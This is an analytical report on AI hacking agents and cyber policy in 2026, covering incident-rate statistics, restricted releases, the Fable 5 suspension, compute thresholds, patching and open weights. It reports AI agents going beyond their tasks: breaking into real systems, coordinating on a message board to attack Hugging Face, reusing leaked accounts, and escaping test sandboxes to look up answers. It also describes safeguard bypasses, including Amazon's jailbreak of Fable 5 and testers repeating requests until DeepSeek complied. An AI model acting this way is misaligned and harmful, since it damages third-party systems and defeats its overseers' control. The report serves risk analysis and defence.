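|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search, 141,006 | 3 incidents | 2 per 100,000 |
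| Anthropic's first search, 141,006 | 6 affected runs | 4 per 100,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search, about 481 million | 4 incidents | 0.8 per 100 million |
| AISI, all models, 122 | 10 affected runs | 8 per 100 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only, 43 | 9 affected runs | 21 per 100 |

The fourth incident can't simply be added to the first three, because it came from transcripts outside the original 141,006. The rate from the wider search is about 2,500 times lower than the first rate, mostly because that search included many runs with no hacking task or internet connection. AISI's rate is far higher because all its agents had a hacking challenge and open internet access.

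At a constant rate, the expected number of incidents grows in proportion to the number of runs. At 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs, a developer that makes 10,000 runs has about a 19% chance of at least one incident. With 100,000 runs the chance is about 88%, and with a million runs the developer should expect about 21 incidents. If the price of a run halves and the developer keeps spending the same amount, the expected number doubles. To keep incidents from increasing, the rate per run has to fall as fast as the number of runs grows. A developer that cuts the rate to a tenth but makes thirty times as many runs should expect three times as many incidents.

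### Longer runs, more copies and better models

However, the rate is unlikely to stay constant. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Difficult tasks had a similar effect. Tasks that no model has solved make up 22% of ExploitGym, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A larger inference budget gives an agent more time to solve a task properly, but also more time to look for an improper solution if the task has no proper one.

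Anthropic's incidents also came from long runs, with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Its replays suggest that length matters partly because an instruction has less effect as more turns pass. When staff reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. An instruction at the start of a day-long run may have even less effect by the end, although Anthropic's experiment didn't test delays that long.

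Running more copies can increase the number of agents involved faster than the number of runs, if the agents can communicate. Suppose each of n agents has a chance p of finding a way out of its test environment. If they work separately, n × p of them get out on average. If any agent that gets out can show all the others how, and they all follow, the average becomes:

n × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

If p is one in 1,000, a group of 100 separate agents produces 0.1 breakouts on average, and a group of 1,000 produces one. If the agents share what they find, the averages rise to 9.5 and 632, so ten times as many agents produce about 66 times as many breakouts.

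Most agents at OpenAI never found the message board, so the formula exaggerates the effect for the whole test, but it is more realistic for the agents that did. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. AISI's agents worked on separate runs, but some found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. AISI's ten affected runs therefore can't count as ten independent events.

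The effect of better models is less clear. OpenAI found that its research model probed systems outside its task more often over one training run, apparently because the training sometimes rewarded this. But when Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Developers can evidently make newer models safer in this respect by training for it. However, the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network.

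### Why the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use

Anthropic's rate of 2 per 100,000 comes from an unusual mixture of hacking tasks, reduced safeguards and accidental internet access. Most customers don't ask an agent to attack anything, and they use models with protections that the tests left out. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness it uses in its products could reduce the tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three of its original incidents. It is reasonable to expect a lower rate in ordinary use, although both companies are assessing their own products after the event.

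Nobody has measured how much lower. Ordinary agents often have legitimate access to the internet and to their users' accounts, and ordinary tasks can also be impossible to complete. In May, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on online documents it couldn't open, and it tried to exploit the internal software service to get online. This happened in a training run without the protections customers get, but an office worker could easily give an agent a similar task.

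A low rate could still produce many incidents. If the rate in ordinary use were 100 times lower than in Anthropic's tests and customers ran a billion tasks, the expected number of incidents would be about 210. Both assumptions are invented. To replace them with measurements, developers would have to search customers' runs as thoroughly as Anthropic searched its own, and nobody can do that for open-weight models on private machines.

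## Evidence on limiting access and speeding up defence

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face by shutting down the models that ran them. Limits on access depend on this kind of control, so they work only while a developer, cloud company or government has it. Faster patching and better-secured devices still help once attackers have the same models as everyone else, but these defences take longer to put in place.

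### Restricted release and the head start it gives

A developer can give its most capable model to selected users first, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI later limited access to the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra.

In June, Anthropic split one model into two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for and block hacking requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, so that a user whose trick gets slightly past them still can't reach the most dangerous abilities.

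Some evidence suggests that restricted release keeps criminals out. In one case from Anthropic's September report, an attacker tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model and failed. But restricted release doesn't prevent accidents by the people who have access. Mythos 5, a restricted model, broke into real systems while its developer was testing it.

The head start should last roughly as long as the lag between open-weight models and the leading ones. If that lag is 4 to 7 months, open-weight models should match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. On one test, an open-weight model came close even sooner. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were due out by 27 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in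 AISI's simulated attack on a company, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The evaluators judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it network access. AISI had said much the same about Mythos Preview in April, less than four months earlier, although Mythos Preview was more reliable, averaging 22 steps.

Z.ai's chief executive gave a longer estimate, telling Elon Musk that the company's GLM models would reach "Mythos-class" before the first quarter of 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*. That would make the head start up to nine months, but he was promoting his own product and didn't have to say which abilities he meant.

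By 2 November, about seven months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had recorded fixes for only about 4% of the open-source flaws it had reported. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed hundreds of flaws in a single version of Firefox. The head start therefore helped organisations that had staff to fix flaws and a quick way to release the fixes, but did much less for projects that rely on volunteers.

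Even when people handle a flaw well, fixing it can take up most of the head start. PHP's developers released the PHP2Shell patch 71 days after the first report. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that, once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Together, those delays come to 126 days, or just over four months, before half the users are safe, assuming the defender finds the flaw on the first day.

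Publishing the patch also ends defenders' head start on that flaw. Restricted release can delay attackers' own search for zero-days, but it does little to prevent attacks that use n-days.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government imposed a much broader limit three days after Anthropic released the two models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that an order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

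The order was almost certainly real. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department imposed it through a private letter, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly announced that he was lifting it.

The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the older Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the suspension removed an ability that anyone could get from other models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, but Amazon and the government had the original report and could check Anthropic's claims.

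Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the suspension began.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| About 12 June | Z.ai begins a closed test of GLM-5.2 |
| 12 June | The US government restricts both Anthropic models |
| 13 June | Z.ai opens GLM-5.2 to all subscribers to its coding service |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
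| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

It is unclear whether the order drove users to a Chinese model. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who thought the rise in the share price of Zhipu, as Z.ai was formerly known, showed that "the market immediately understood the opening". But a share price reflects what investors expect and doesn't measure how many users switched. A strong free model would also have attracted some of them without a ban, and the ban and the model's release came too close together to separate their effects.

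The order didn't create GLM-5.2. In its report on the launch, *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 said that a closed test had begun about two days earlier. At most, the order affected when Z.ai launched the model, and Interconnects suspects the company chose an unusual Saturday launch for the publicity.

The episode also can't show whether suspending a model prevents attacks. Attackers lost very little, because Fable 5 already refused hacking tasks and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The Glasswing partners went without Mythos 5, which they were using for defence, for at least two weeks. Monthly attack counts already vary by several cases, so any effect on them would be almost impossible to see.

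The suspension does show that a government can withdraw a hosted model in less than five hours. Nobody could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 after 16 June. However, GLM-5.2 was a poor substitute for Anthropic's restricted models. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. Anyone who hosts the model can remove its refusals.

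Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests, and CyberScoop expects this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. OpenAI objected that this shouldn't "become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

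Anthropic has since proposed that companies rate each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. On the first measure, the same method becomes less serious as open-weight models improve. A severe restriction on a closed model therefore makes most sense soon after release, when no open-weight model can do the same work.

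### Rules based on training compute

Governments can also set extra rules for developers that use a lot of compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect its weights.

Training compute is easy to estimate in advance, but it's an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 have similar general ability, but Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute put Claude well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and DeepSeek well below it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be matched in two years with only about 1.1 × 10^24.

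Users can also make up for less training by running a model for longer. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. MIRI estimates that a user with about 25 times the usual inference compute could then get results like those of a model trained with ten times as many operations.

Someone who downloads a model does no training, and an attack needs only a tiny fraction of the compute that training does. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters per token, so a simulated attack with 100 million tokens takes about 8 × 10^18 operations. More than a million such attacks would take 10^25 operations. A threshold low enough to cover one attacker's use of a model would also cover a very large number of ordinary businesses.

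Supporters of thresholds reply that the rules are meant for the first developers to reach a dangerous ability. Heim and Pilz argue that governments can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time", by overseeing the large investors who are usually first. They want these developers to test for dangerous abilities, share what they find with governments and guard against theft.

The events of 2026 mostly support this reply. Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI recorded and for most of the best-documented accidents. A compute threshold therefore covers the companies where agents have caused the most trouble so far. But the duties would have to apply during development to prevent similar accidents, because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

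A threshold can also cover an open-weight model if the government can require tests before the developer publishes the weights. This works only for developers that the government can regulate.

### Export controls and identity checks

The United States also restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which should make it harder for Chinese companies to train and run the best models. Kimi K3 is a difficult case for this policy because its developer, Moonshot, either got around the controls or built a model that can complete AISI's simulated attack without breaking them. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on barred Nvidia chips and on the outputs of US models. Moonshot had not responded. The controls may still have delayed Kimi K3 or made it weaker,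 but nobody can observe what Moonshot would have built with unlimited chips.

Chip controls are much less effective once a developer releases a model, because an attacker needs only a few chips to run it. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes draft Chinese rules from October 2026 that would limit the tools themselves, banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Defenders also use tools for finding vulnerabilities, so the restrictions would affect them as well as attackers.

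Cloud companies could check the identity of anyone who rents a large number of chips. That would help investigators trace an attack and might deter a customer who expected to be anonymous. But an eight-card server that can run GLM-5.2 rents for about $4,000 a week at the price used earlier, which is a normal bill for a small company. The cloud company could verify its customer and still not know what the model was doing. A thief using someone else's verified account would also get past the check.

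The June suspension showed that providers are far from being able to apply such rules precisely. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic had to cut off all users to comply.

Identity checks may do more to slow an AI system that tries to rent its own machines. Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not yet reliably pass these checks in early 2026. However, an agent that has broken into a company's cloud account wouldn't face them.

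### Faster installation

Models can already write many patches, as the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge showed. Getting patches installed is a separate problem, and installing them slightly faster won't do much against the fastest attackers.

Suppose users install a patch at a constant rate, with half of them protected after 55 days, as in Verizon's estimate. The table shows how many would still be exposed after four days, when the PaperCut attacks began, and after 80 days, VulnCheck's recent median time from publication to known exploitation.

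| Time for half of users to install the patch | Still exposed after 4 days | Still exposed after 80 days |
|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 95% | 36% |
| 27.5 days | 90% | 13% |
| 7 days | 67% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 day | 6% | Almost none |

Halving the installation time would greatly reduce the number of victims if the attacker is slow, but would barely reduce it if the attacker strikes within four days. In practice, some users update at once and others never do, so the figures for 80 days are too optimistic.

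WordPress probably came closest to the bottom row with its forced automatic updates in July. But automatic updates spread mistakes just as quickly as fixes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A hospital that delays updates until it has tested them is responding to a real danger. With cheap compute, vendors could test each patch against many configurations before release, which would give such organisations less reason to wait.

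Installing patches faster helps against both deliberate attacks and accidents, because an AI agent that breaks out of a test encounters the same machines, patched or not, as a criminal does. The benefit also lasts, since it doesn't depend on who has which model.

### Cheap devices and hijacked computers

Many cheap devices can't be patched, so the best time to secure them is before anyone sells them. Zhou and Freeman's test machines had an open debugging connection that required no login, a weakness a manufacturer can easily remove. Since April 2024, British law has barred companies from selling consumer smart devices with easily guessed default passwords. Such laws don't protect the devices already in people's homes, which may stay there for years.

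Internet providers can protect some of those homes by disconnecting infected devices. Mirai infections disappeared faster when providers did this. In the population model for self-replicating AI, that difference turned slow growth into decline in two of the four cases. The Mirai figures are some of the best evidence for any defence against replication, though Mirai was ordinary malware that didn't rewrite itself to avoid removal.

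Police and courts can also shut down a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. In January 2021, police forces from several countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to spread other malware. Emotet was spreading again by November. In January 2024, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed malware from hundreds of home and office routers that Chinese state hackers had been using. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Restarting a router removed the FBI's protection, and the router could then be infected again.

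Taking over central servers or closing a stolen account would work well against a hybrid worm that contacts one model for help. Both would be much less effective against copies that each carry a model and find their own targets. Defenders would have to clean or disconnect the devices running those copies, as the internet providers did with Mirai.

Stolen cloud accounts are easier to deal with because the provider tracks their spending. When a company that normally spends $200 a day on AI suddenly spends $100,000, the provider could automatically suspend the account until the owner confirms the charges. A limit of $1,000 a day would have cut the largest thefts by 99% or more, but $1,000 still pays for about 11 of AISI's simulated attacks with Opus.

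### The dispute over open weights and offensive tools

*Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models*, by the campaign group PauseAI, proposes that governments ban training models that can find zero-day exploits, because attackers need only one flaw and can use it faster than defenders can install a patch. If such models exist anyway, the group wants developers to test them before release, protect their weights and use them to get flaws fixed first.

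Models that can find zero-days are already on sale, so the ban comes too late to prevent that ability, but it could prevent further gains. The ban would also be hard to limit to hacking, because much of what makes a general-purpose model like Mythos Preview good at finding flaws also makes it good at fixing programs. A government that enforced the ban would probably have to stop the training of most advanced programming models. PauseAI might accept that, but few companies would. PauseAI's fallback proposals are more practical, and Project Glasswing already follows the last of them.

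Supporters of open weights think wide access helps defenders. Moonshot argues that it lets more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. AISI adds that users can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, that the developer can't withdraw it, and that researchers can use the weights for safety work. The June suspension showed Anthropic's customers why it matters that a model can't be withdrawn. There is also some evidence of defensive use. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry recommended GLM-5.2 for a "frontier-like" cybersecurity experience, its first such recommendation of an open-weight model.

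Critics point out that the developer gives up control of the model. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", because nobody can monitor private copies or update their safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers repeated their requests a few times until it complied. Accidents are also harder to contain. In a test by the research company Frontier Security, Kimi K3 found a gap in its isolated environment and looked up the answers online. It did no further damage, but if it had, its developer, Moonshot, couldn't have recalled the model.

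OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the US government to consider restricting open-weight models trained on a closed model's outputs without permission. Both companies compete with those models, so their safety arguments deserve the same scrutiny as Moonshot's arguments for openness.

Moonshot has tried a compromise with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and said that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own hacking test, the filtered model scored 81.0% and an unfiltered version scored 90.5%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the filtered model still did better than its predecessor. Nobody has independently checked these results or shown how much it would cost a user to train the missing skills back in.

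In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) doubt that filtering can work, because many attacks depend on general reasoning about programs rather than on remembered examples. They consider AI-driven attacks inevitable and want defenders to build the best offensive agents. They propose testing agents on every stage of an attack, training them specifically to find unknown flaws, and keeping them in audited cyber ranges. Defenders would then use what the agents learned to train other agents that can only defend.

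Project Glasswing supports part of Zhuo and colleagues' case, because defenders with a strong hacking model found thousands of flaws. But since then, too few people have been available to check reports and install fixes, and better offensive agents would add to that backlog. Zhuo and colleagues also argue that access controls fail partly because restricted models can leak or be copied, but the same is true of the agents they want to build. Several of the 2026 accidents began in supposedly isolated test environments, much like the cyber ranges in their plan.
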